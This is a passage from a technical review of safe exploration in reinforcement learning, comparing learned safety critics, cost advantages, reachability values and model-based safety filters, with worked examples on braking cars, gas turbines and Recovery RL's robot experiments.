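# Learned safety critics and model-based safety filters in reinforcement learning: errors, violations and sample costs

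## Deciding whether an action is safe before taking it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a state (for a robot, its position and the speeds of its joints), chooses an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Each such round is one environment interaction. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects as much reward as it can. Early in training the policy is often close to random, so the agent tries bad actions along with good ones. Bad actions are harmless in a simulator but can do damage on a real robot or in a power plant. The problem of letting an agent learn without doing such damage is called safe exploration. To avoid the damage, the agent needs some way to judge an action before taking it. One family of methods trains a neural network to predict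 harm. Another uses a model of the environment to predict each action's consequences and blocks the actions it predicts will cause harm.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through some numbers: with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so that with steps of 0.1 seconds a $\gamma$ of 0.95 amounts to caring about the next 2 seconds or so. This second reading matters once an agent adds up harm instead of reward. At $\gamma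 = 0.95$ a crash ten seconds away has a weight of about 0.006, and a prediction of discounted harm will hardly register it.

A reinforcement learning problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The agent normally does not know the transition function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls algorithms model-based if they use a model of the environment for learning, and model-free if they improve the policy by trial and error alone.

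### Cost, violations and the constrained problem

The obvious way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward when something goes wrong. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had two objections. A designer cannot check in advance which size of penalty corresponds to the safety she wants: if it is too small the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. And a penalty that yields a safe policy at the end of training puts no limit on what happens before the end. They argued that the field should standardise on an older formalism, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps a second number, the cost, apart from the reward. The agent then looks for

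$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c$ its expected total cost, and $d$ a limit that the designer picks.

A simple cost is 1 in states the designer has declared unsafe (the robot has fallen over, the car touches the wall) and 0 everywhere else. These states form the unsafe set, and each entry into it is a violation.

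A limit on expected cost is a weaker demand than it sounds. Suppose the limit is 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, an episode being one run from start to finish. A robot that spends a single step in the unsafe set in every tenth episode meets the limit. So does a robot that spends a hundred steps there in one episode out of a thousand. The first fails a hundred times as often as the second, and the CMDP treats them as equally safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven ways of writing the safety constraint, and one inequality in their survey settles how these two quantities relate:

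$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le E[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A designer who wants at most one failing episode in ten can guarantee it by limiting the average number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.1. This limit also rejects policies that fail very rarely but take many unsafe steps when they do. If a failure ends the episode, as in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the average equals the probability of failure, because no episode contains more than one unsafe step.

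Neither version forbids failure. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that CMDPs still permit rare catastrophes on individual runs, and instead require the probability of ever entering the unsafe set to be exactly zero. This is a different problem from the CMDP with a small $d$, and a method that does well on one may be no help with the other.

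A safety limit can apply only to the final policy or also to the policies used during training. A method could produce a safe policy after a hundred thousand interactions but crash the robot four hundred times along the way. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) defines safe exploration as finding a final policy with the highest return while keeping the probability of being in an unsafe state below some $\delta$ for every policy along the way. The first policy is exempt because it has to run before the agent knows anything about its environment.

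The 2019 benchmark of Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on 18 simulated navigation tasks. One was PPO-Lagrangian, which takes a standard learning algorithm (PPO) and adds a penalty that adapts to how well the agent is keeping to the cost limit. At the end of training, its cost above the limit was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, whereas its cost per interaction over the whole run was 24.5% of unconstrained PPO's. Some of the difference arises because the second figure also counts the cost that the limit allows, but the final policy's cost is clearly a poor guide to how much harm the agent did while learning.

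*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning guarantees safety neither during training nor after deployment. It presents an algorithm and proves that, if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability the policy never exceeds the safety limit during training by more than a certain margin. The margin is the bias in the agent's estimates plus a sampling term that shrinks as the agent runs more episodes per update. The number of episodes the proof requires grows slightly faster than the number of policy parameters, so it is large for a neural network. The paper also acknowledges that the implementation tested on a humanoid robot and a small drone does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

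### States that are already lost

A car driving towards a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs $v^2/2a = 100/10 = 10$ metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, even if the driver brakes at once and as hard as possible. Yet if a designer defines "unsafe" as "in contact with the wall", the car's state at 8 metres counts as safe.

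*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself unsafe, but from which every course of action ends in the unsafe set. It illustrates the term with a car in such a state and a pedestrian. An action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state from which nobody can prevent failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

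Checking only the next state is therefore close to useless here. Suppose the check runs every tenth of a second. At 10 m/s the car travels a metre in that time, so the check allows it to coast until the wall is about a metre away. Even if it brakes from there, it hits the wall at 9.5 m/s. To catch the mistake in time, the check has to cover the 2 seconds the car needs to stop, which is 20 steps. At 20 m/s it would have to cover 40 steps.

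The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) used the term "supercritical" for states from which damage can no longer be avoided, and built a small gas turbine simulation to study them. The turbine has a fuel level between 0 and 1 and a "humming" in its combustion chamber that can wreck it. More fuel brings more reward, but each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel is above one half. The controller can change the fuel by at most 0.05 per step. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, the published equations give a reward of about 3.2, compared with an average of 1.17 for the best possible policy. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, crossing the paper's damage threshold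 on the sixth step. Cutting more slowly makes the humming higher still. In this state, neither the reward nor the distance from the unsafe set indicated the danger.

Thomas and colleagues point out that an engineer can usually list the unsafe states from common sense but cannot list the irrecoverable ones, because those depend on how the system moves, which for a car includes its brakes, its load and the road surface. They consider the problem manageable because a violation tends to follow soon after an irrecoverable state, and they assume that it always does so within some number of steps $H^*$. A planner with a perfect model and a horizon (the number of future steps that it looks ahead) of at least $H^*$ can then avoid both kinds of state. This assumption seems fair for cars and falling robots, but it is less obvious for systems in which damage builds up slowly, and their theory does not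 cover those. Their setting is also deterministic. With unbounded random disturbances, no state would be entirely safe in the sense of Hans and colleagues, who require a policy that can guarantee safety, so safety would have to be expressed as a probability.

### A number or a forecast

So somebody or something has to work out which states are irrecoverable, and there are two broad ways to do it.

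The first is a learned safety predictor, which takes the current state and a proposed action and outputs a single score for how dangerous the action is. If the score estimates future cost or the probability of failure, the predictor is a safety critic. If it measures how much more dangerous the action is than what some reference policy would do in the same state, it is a cost advantage. Given "8 metres from the wall, 10 m/s, brake", a good critic returns a failure probability near 1, but not when the crash will happen or why. A signal that reports each failure as it happens is enough to train the critic, so nobody has to specify the unsafe set.

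The other is a dynamics model. It takes in the same state and action and predicts the next state, or a range of possible next states. For the car, it predicts a distance from the wall of 7.0 metres after one step of braking and 6.1 after two. To judge the action, a program feeds each prediction back into the model with a further action, repeats this up to the horizon, and checks whether any predicted state is in the unsafe set. For the car, the program finds that the model predicts contact with the wall at the twelfth step. Here the designer does have to supply the unsafe set in a form that a program can test, and something has to choose the further actions.

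A safety filter uses the judgement of either a critic or a model to let acceptable actions through and replace the others. The replacement often comes from a backup policy, a controller designed only to bring the system back to safety. A critic can give the wrong value for a state unlike those in its training data. A model can be slightly off at every step, and because each prediction is the input to the next, these errors compound as the horizon grows. Extending a model-based filter's horizon to catch irrecoverable states that a short one misses therefore makes the filter rely on worse predictions.

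### The charge against neural predictors

Anderson and colleagues introduced SPICE, a method that computes its filter from a learned one-step model. They argued that neural predictors of safety "can require numerous potentially-unsafe environment interactions for training and also ...". The comparison between critics and models depends largely on whether these two claims are true, and one is stronger than the other.

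There is a good argument that a safety critic needs more failures to learn from than a dynamics model does. A dynamics model learns how the system moves from every interaction, whether or not anything went wrong, while a critic learns what is dangerous mainly from failures. If a robot falls once in ten thousand steps, the model gets ten thousand examples and the critic gets one fall. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who build critics themselves, accept part of this argument. They state that an agent learning purely online, with only a yes-or-no failure signal, must fail at least a few times. Whether critics need only a few failures or many is still disputed.

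The early gas turbine simulation by Hans and colleagues is evidence against this criticism. Their agent used a learned safety function, a form of safety predictor, and explored most of the safe region without one damaging step. But in one experiment it had a safe controller to fall back on, and in the other it had 324 recorded steps from a teacher. The system also had only two state variables, and the predictor was a local quadratic fit instead of a neural network. The criticism is therefore most plausible for a network that starts with neither a safe controller nor old data, and much less plausible for one that has either.

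The half of the argument about approximation error looks weaker, because a learned model has approximation errors too. Anderson and colleagues respond that their filter allows a violation only if the model is wrong, whereas methods that merely make the policy *likely* to be safe under the model can fail even when the model is right. This is a reason to expect fewer violations, but not proof, because the outcome depends on how wrong each network or model is in the states that matter. Anderson and colleagues also concede that a critic may be better at catching violations far in the future, beyond their filter's horizon. Their filter also offers no protection during the first batch of interactions, when there is no model yet.

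An experiment that is to settle these questions has to report at least the number of environment interactions, the violations during training, the violations after training, and the reward. Only real steps count as interactions. Steps that an agent takes inside its own model don't count, which is much of a model's appeal. Violations during training should be counted over the same number of interactions for every method. Oh and colleagues do this, using 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on another. Ray and colleagues prefer the average cost per interaction, but admit that a very long run can mask poor safety early in training. Violations after training need a separate count, which depends on whether the filter is still on. Reward is needed because an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing.

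Papers are more likely to leave out computing time, which can determine whether a method is usable. Anderson and colleagues left MPC-RCE, a model-based competitor, out of their experiments after it completed an average of 162 episodes in two days. A filter on a robot that acts ten times a second has a tenth of a second to check each action. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that learns its safety check without an explicit model of the system, and reports that it needs substantially less computation per step than conventional model-based predictive filters.

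## Neural networks trained to predict failure

A neural network learns to reproduce its training targets, so the choice of target determines what a safety predictor can warn about. Researchers have used four main kinds of target: the probability of failing later, the extra future cost of an action compared with following the old policy, a safety measurement at the next step, and the smallest safety margin along the future path.

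### The probability of failing later

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic to estimate the probability that an agent fails at some point after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They called the method SQRL, for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The only safety information it needs is a label $I(s)$, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A failure ends the episode. The critic has to satisfy

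$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,E\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. This is a Bellman equation, one that defines the value of a state through the value of the next.

Training spreads each failure backwards through the steps that led to it. If a robot falls, the fallen state scores 1. The action just before it scores $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, the one before that $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^2$, and so on, provided these actions always end in a fall. If they lead to a fall only a third of the time, their scores are a third as large. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is separate from the discount for reward, so a designer can make an agent plan far ahead for reward but only a short way ahead for danger.

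The critic's score always depends on the policy that chooses the later actions, since an otherwise harmless action may be fatal if reckless ones follow it. Early in training the policy is close to random, so a critic trained on all the data would rate cautious actions as dangerous because reckless ones followed them in the early episodes. SQRL instead trains its critic on recent episodes in which the critic has already screened the actions.

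SQRL works in two stages. The agent first learns an easier task and trains the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, then uses the critic on a harder task. In the harder stage of a two-dimensional navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell into a pit in about 1% of episodes. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s and then learned to run at 0.4 m/s fell about 5% of the time. With the same learning algorithm but no critic, it fell roughly three times as often. A simulated hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any competing method, though the algorithm without a critic did the task better. These figures exclude failures in the first stage.

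Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second stage keeps its discounted failure probability below the chosen threshold, under four assumptions that they do not make for their experiments. One is that the critic makes no errors. Another is that every state outside the unsafe set has an action that can lead to another state outside that set. In a deterministic environment, this rules out irrecoverable states, such as a car heading at 10 m/s toward a wall an inch away, so the theorem does not cover the cases that make the problem hard.

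### The extra cost of a new policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used a relative measure. Let $V_C^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted future cost if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ the same quantity if it takes action $a$ first. The cost advantage is the difference:

$$A_C^\pi(s,a) = Q_C^\pi(s,a) - V_C^\pi(s).$$

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) collects data with the old policy $\pi$, estimates the cost advantages, and looks for a new policy $\pi'$ with more reward that satisfies

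$$J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^\pi(s,a)\right] \le d.$$

Suppose the old policy has an expected cost of 20, the limit $d$ is 25, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Then $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage of at most 0.05.

The average runs over states that the old policy visited, because the data contain no others. A new policy soon reaches different states, where the estimate may be wrong. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, a limit $\delta$ on how much the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

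$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that is largest. This is a weak guarantee for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If an unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound already permits everything once $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.07.

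In experiments, CPO kept closer to the cost limit than its bound guarantees. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there in every task. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method, which raises a penalty on cost while the policy is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. That method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. On one task, its cost jumped at around the 350th round of training, when a four-legged robot learned to run faster than the penalty could adapt. A fixed penalty did even worse. With a weight of 1, the same robot ignored the limit, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

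CPO sometimes exceeds its cost limit because the practical version solves a linearised problem using estimates from samples. When no permitted update satisfies the constraint, it makes one that ignores reward and only reduces cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) objects that these repairs take extra steps and do not always work. In most of their tests, Achiam and colleagues constrained the raw cost plus a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, so this model-free method had some help from a model.

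### The next step only

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted no violations at all and accepted a much shorter view to get there. Their network predicts how a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, will change in one step. If $\bar c(s)$ is its present value, the prediction is

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

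The network takes in the state and outputs the vector $g(s)$, which gives the sensitivity of the measurement to each component of the action. The prediction is linear in the action, and this is what makes the method fast. To find the permitted action closest to the proposed action $a$ under a limit $C$, a program needs only

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s).$$

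Suppose the room is at 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, the sensitivities are (2, 1), and the policy proposes (1, 0.5). The predicted temperature is 24 + 2 + 0.5 = 26.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C above the limit. This gives $\lambda$ = 1.5/5 = 0.3 and a corrected action of (0.4, 0.2), which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 25 °C. With several limits, the formula is still exact if only one limit requires a correction at a time.

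Dalal and colleagues trained these predictors, which had a single layer of 10 hidden neurons, on 1,000 episodes of random actions in each of four simulated tasks. They then trained agents using a standard algorithm with the correction in place, ten times per task, and found no violations in the test episodes run after each training episode. Without the correction, the agents violated the limits often, and adding penalties near the walls, at six different widths, did not solve the problem. On the two tasks with a spaceship, only the corrected agent learned to reach its target. The count of zero leaves out violations that occurred while collecting the predictors' training data, when an episode ended whenever the agent broke a limit.

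When the researchers collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted more accurately on held-out data but protected the agent less well. Low average error on logged data therefore does not prove that a network will predict correctly for the actions a new policy proposes.

The formula also has no term for movement that happens without any action. A ship gliding towards a wall with its engines off has $a = 0$, so the formula predicts that its distance to the wall will not change, whatever the network has learned. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by starting the correction early, at 0.05 from the wall in a corridor of width 1. This gap is enough for a slow ship, but the car from the introduction would need 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. A fixed gap large enough for the higher speed would keep the car farther from the wall than necessary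 at lower speeds.

### The worst moment on the path

Control engineers have long had an exact way to find irrecoverable states, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let $l(s)$ be a safety margin, for instance the distance to the wall, with negative values inside the unsafe set. The reachability value is the smallest margin that the agent will meet if it does its best to keep that margin large:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} l(s_t).$$

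A state is recoverable exactly when its value is not negative. In the car example, suppose the wall is replaced by a line on the road that the car can overshoot. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so the value is 5 when it is 15 metres from the line and −2 when it is 8 metres away. A sum of costs would instead measure how long the car spends beyond the line. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that safety in practice depends on the worst moment, not on the total or average that most constrained methods had measured.

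The exact calculation divides the state space into a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Four or five variables are about the limit. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, replaced the grid with reinforcement learning. For a network that scores actions, the update is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\left\{l(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

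This equation passes back the smaller of the present margin and the best margin still available, whereas SQRL's passes back a discounted failure. It also assumes the best possible next action rather than the one the current policy would take, which matches the definition of an irrecoverable state. However, it requires a distance, $l(s)$, at every step rather than just a yes-or-no label.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) compared learning rules on identical data from random actions, in two small systems where the true answer could be calculated. In one, a particle had to stay within a range, and in the other, a car with constant speed had to reach a circle. Each network's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen bad state as worse than a randomly chosen good one. The reachability rule scored close to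 1 in both systems. SQRL's rule did reasonably well with the particle and poorly with the car, and the rule from Conservative Safety Critics, which deliberately overestimates danger, did worse than SQRL's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because only the reachability rule received distances. The results are therefore fair evidence that distances are useful, but weaker evidence about the learning rules themselves.

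In another experiment, agents learned to drive a racing car from camera images. With a safety controller calculated from a simple textbook model of a car, a new agent completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without it, though at first it drove at under 10 km/h. The percentage fell as the agent learned to drive faster, because the controller responded to danger by braking fully and steering to the centre of the track, which made the car spin at higher speeds. An agent with a learned reachability critic and a learned safety controller recovered more smoothly and performed best of the agents tested. The textbook model was less reliable here than the learned critic because it left out the loss of grip.

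### From a score to a decision

SQRL uses the score to filter actions. It draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose score is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, and picks among the rest according to the probabilities the policy gave them. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. A higher threshold allows more risk. In the lava-pit task, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ walked around both pits, while one with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ crossed the narrow bridge between them.

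Resampling can only choose from what the policy proposes. If a policy almost never brakes, a handful of samples may not contain a single braking action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave the job to a separate recovery policy, a learned form of backup policy. The task policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the agent executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

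where $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is a critic of the same kind as SQRL's and the recovery policy has learned to make its score as low as possible. The task policy trains on reward alone.

If the task policy proposes full speed and the recovery policy brakes instead, training on the executed action teaches the task policy nothing about the result of its own proposal. Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action in place of the executed one. The task policy then learns that proposing full speed in that state leads to the car slowing down and earning little reward, so it stops proposing it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

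The correction of Dalal and colleagues also acts before the action, as do resampling and the recovery policy. A Lagrange penalty acts later. It adds the score to the policy's objective with a weight $\nu$, which follows the rule

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right)$$

with a step size $\alpha$. The weight rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit, so violations are how the method finds out that it has to be stricter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers not to mistake such a penalty for a hard safety filter. CPO has the same limitation in a milder form. It checks a whole policy before adopting it, but once the policy is running, nothing stops a particular action. SQRL combines the two approaches in its second stage: the filter stops bad actions, and a Lagrange penalty teaches the policy to propose fewer of them. A cost advantage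 can serve as a filter too, if a program compares each proposed action with a threshold, as advantage-based intervention does.

### How discounting blurs the boundary

An ideal safety predictor would give one score to all recoverable states and another to all irrecoverable ones. With discounting, the score instead falls gradually as failure gets further away. The car at 8 metres hits the wall on the twelfth step even under full braking. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.95$, an error-free critic gives it a score of $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$. An action with a 57% chance of a crash at the next step and no danger afterwards gets the same score. If one reads $1-\gamma$ as the chance of stopping at each step, as before, a discounted safety value is exactly the probability of staying safe until that random stop, as *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) explains.

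The discount and the threshold together set how early a filter reacts. Certain failure $k$ steps away scores $\gamma^k$, which is above $\varepsilon$ only if

$$k < \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}.$$

On one of their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which gives at most five steps of warning. That may be enough for a slow point in a maze, but the car needs 20 steps and would crash.

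There are two reasons to keep the discount below 1. First, if $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 1$, a critic that gives every action in every state a score of 1 satisfies SQRL's equation exactly, because the right side becomes $I + (1-I)\cdot 1 = 1$. Training could then converge to a critic that predicts failure everywhere. With a discount below 1, the equation has only one solution, and every round of exact updates brings the scores closer to it, a property called contraction. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives this as the reason deep reinforcement learning can approximate reachability values at all. Second, in practice, when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount, high scores spread out from the obstacles until the scores no longer distinguished safe from unsafe states.

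Reachability values have the same weakness, and their error makes some unsafe states look safe. The term $(1-\gamma)\,l(s)$ adds the present margin to the score, and while a car approaches a line, that margin is always better than the worst one to come. For the car at 10 m/s, the update above puts the boundary between safe and lost at 7.1 metres if $\gamma$ is 0.95 and at 9.3 metres if it is 0.99. The true boundary is at 10 metres. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a car 8 metres from the line therefore scores about 0.9 and counts as safe, although it cannot stop in time. These figures include no network error. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies these values to humanoid robots, notes that the discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

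A larger penalty can restore the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states for critics that add up failures. Suppose the system is deterministic, the critic describes the best possible policy and, as Thomas and colleagues assume for their $H^*$, an irrecoverable state always leads to failure within $H$ steps. Then recoverable states score 0 and irrecoverable ones at least $\gamma^H$. If the penalty for a failure is $\gamma^{-H}$ instead of 1, every irrecoverable state scores at least 1, and a threshold just below 1 separates the two groups. For the car, with $H = 20$, the penalty has to be 2.8 at a discount of 0.95 and 87 at 0.8.

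Ordinary Q-learning is enough to train a safety filter on a penalty rescaled on this principle. Engineers have tested such a filter in simulation on a double integrator (a mass moved by a force) and on a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer, and then on a physical soft robotic limb. A method that needs no model suits a soft limb because the limb's bending is hard to describe in equations. In noisy systems, rescaling can make the filter too cautious. With a penalty of 87 and a discount of 0.8, the filter rejects any action with more than about a 1.4% chance of failure at the next step, even if the task allows far more risk. Rescaling also doesn't help if the network is too coarse to distinguish a score of 0.01 from 0 before the rescaling.

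Another approach drops the discount and fixes the number of steps. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains its network for short time spans first, then for longer ones, so that exact values pass backwards without requiring contraction. It keeps a discount as an option, because discounting gives the network a denser training signal.

### Recovery RL's experiments

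Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. In three of the simulated tasks, a point moved through a plane with obstacles. In another, it navigated a maze using images, and in the other two, a gripper had to pull out a block without toppling the others. Before the agent began training, the critic and the recovery policy learned from recorded steps that included deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, for instance, the researchers repeatedly steered the agent into the nearest obstacle.

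The recovery policy has two versions, which use the same kind of critic. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action the critic scores lowest. The model-based version learns a dynamics model, predicts the outcomes of several hundred candidate action sequences, and chooses the sequence with the lowest critic score summed over its steps.

The main measure was the ratio of task successes to violations, with 1 added to each count. By this ratio, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better in simulation than the next best of five earlier safe methods. Four of these five used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mostly tests how methods use a critic's score rather than how they learn it. The ratio rewards extreme caution, though. An agent with 10 successes and no violations gets a ratio of 11, which is higher than the ratio of about 10 for an agent with 100 successes and 9 violations.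 Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best competitor in the block task with a second, moving arm.

On the point-navigation and maze tasks, both versions of the recovery policy beat all the earlier methods. On the block tasks, only the model-based version did clearly better. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a network trained to find the lowest-scoring actions will also find actions that the critic mistakenly scores too low. A planner that adds up scores over 15 predicted steps depends less on any single score.

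They also recorded which policy was in control when each violation happened. The values in the table's warning column are calculated from the formula above and the published discounts and thresholds, assuming the critic makes no errors.

| Task | Recorded steps (with violations) | Longest warning, model-free / model-based | Violations with recovery policy in control, model-free / model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
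| Maze | 10,000 (1,163) | 2 / 2 steps | 83% / 86% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 (363) | 4 / 6 steps | 95% / 98% |
| Block extraction, moving arm | 20,000 (896) | 6 / 8 steps | 55% / 27% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 (3,466) | 5 / 5 steps | 72% / 58% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 (649) | 5 steps / not tested | 0% / not tested |

In plain block extraction, nearly all violations came after the recovery policy had taken over. The count does not show whether the policy was poor or took over too late, but a late takeover is a strong possibility because warnings came six steps ahead at most. On the surgical robot, all violations happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had not flagged the actions that caused them. A better recovery policy would not have prevented those violations.

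Recovery RL was tested on a robot that had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only an overhead camera. It achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. The experiment compared it with only an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian one, with three runs per method.

In block extraction, results became much worse without pretraining on recorded data, but only somewhat worse when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. As few as 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

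### What later work changed

Several methods from 2026 keep this division of labour but replace a part of it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a critic for the best possible behaviour, as reachability does. A backup policy supplies low-harm actions for the critic's training targets. A second network, the filter, learns to find an action that meets the safety condition or, if there is none, one that does less harm. As in Recovery RL, the task policy trains on reward alone. Because the discounted value can differ from the true one and the network adds its own errors, *FAITH* treats a passing score as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

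*SafeExplorer* (2026) concentrates on the recovery policy and keeps it as a permanent fallback. Including falls that happened while the recovery policy was learning, it reduced falls in training by a factor of 21.3 on HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot), 2.0 on the four-legged Ant, and 2.8 on Go1 (a model of a commercial robot dog). On Go1, the fallback still intervened occasionally after 16 million steps. On a two-legged walker, weak recovery controllers caused about three times as many falls as the standard algorithm PPO had on its own, and they also ruined the learning of the task. *SafeExplorer* recommends using recorded data to measure how often a recovery controller catches a fall before letting an agent depend on it.

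In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared two recovery policies under one kind of critic. *SEVI* (2026) instead holds the recovery policy and the task learner fixed and varies the critic and the rule for handing over control, so that any difference in safety comes from those two. Its recovery policy for real robots learns from 200 trajectories in which a person steers the robot out of states close to failure. It needs so few because it only has to return the robot to safety, not finish the task. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) replaces the critic with a learned model that predicts several steps ahead, and uses Recovery RL's critic as the baseline.

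*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) applies reachability values to learning from recorded data alone. It uses them to mark the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint at every step, and warns that training a policy together with separate value functions for reward and safety can be unstable. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's update, which is nearly unchanged since 2017.

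## How a predictor's errors become violations

Discounting can make even an error-free critic react too late. A trained critic also makes errors. If it underestimates the danger of an action, the filter lets the action through and the agent may end up in the unsafe set. Overestimating the danger makes the filter block useful actions, which reduces the agent's reward.

Overestimates of risk also tend to last longer than underestimates. An agent that keeps taking an action whose risk is underestimated will eventually fail, and training on that failure raises the predicted risk, so correcting an underestimate usually takes a violation. A filter blocks actions whose risk is overestimated, so the agent never collects the data that would lower the prediction, and the error can be permanent.

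A critic that predicts reward can be less accurate than one that predicts safety. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on learning from recorded data, points out that a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly. If it overrates every action by 5, the best action still gets the highest score. A safety filter, however, compares each score with a fixed limit, so a critic that underestimates the danger of every action by 0.05 will let dangerous actions through even if it ranks them perfectly.

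### Where the errors come from

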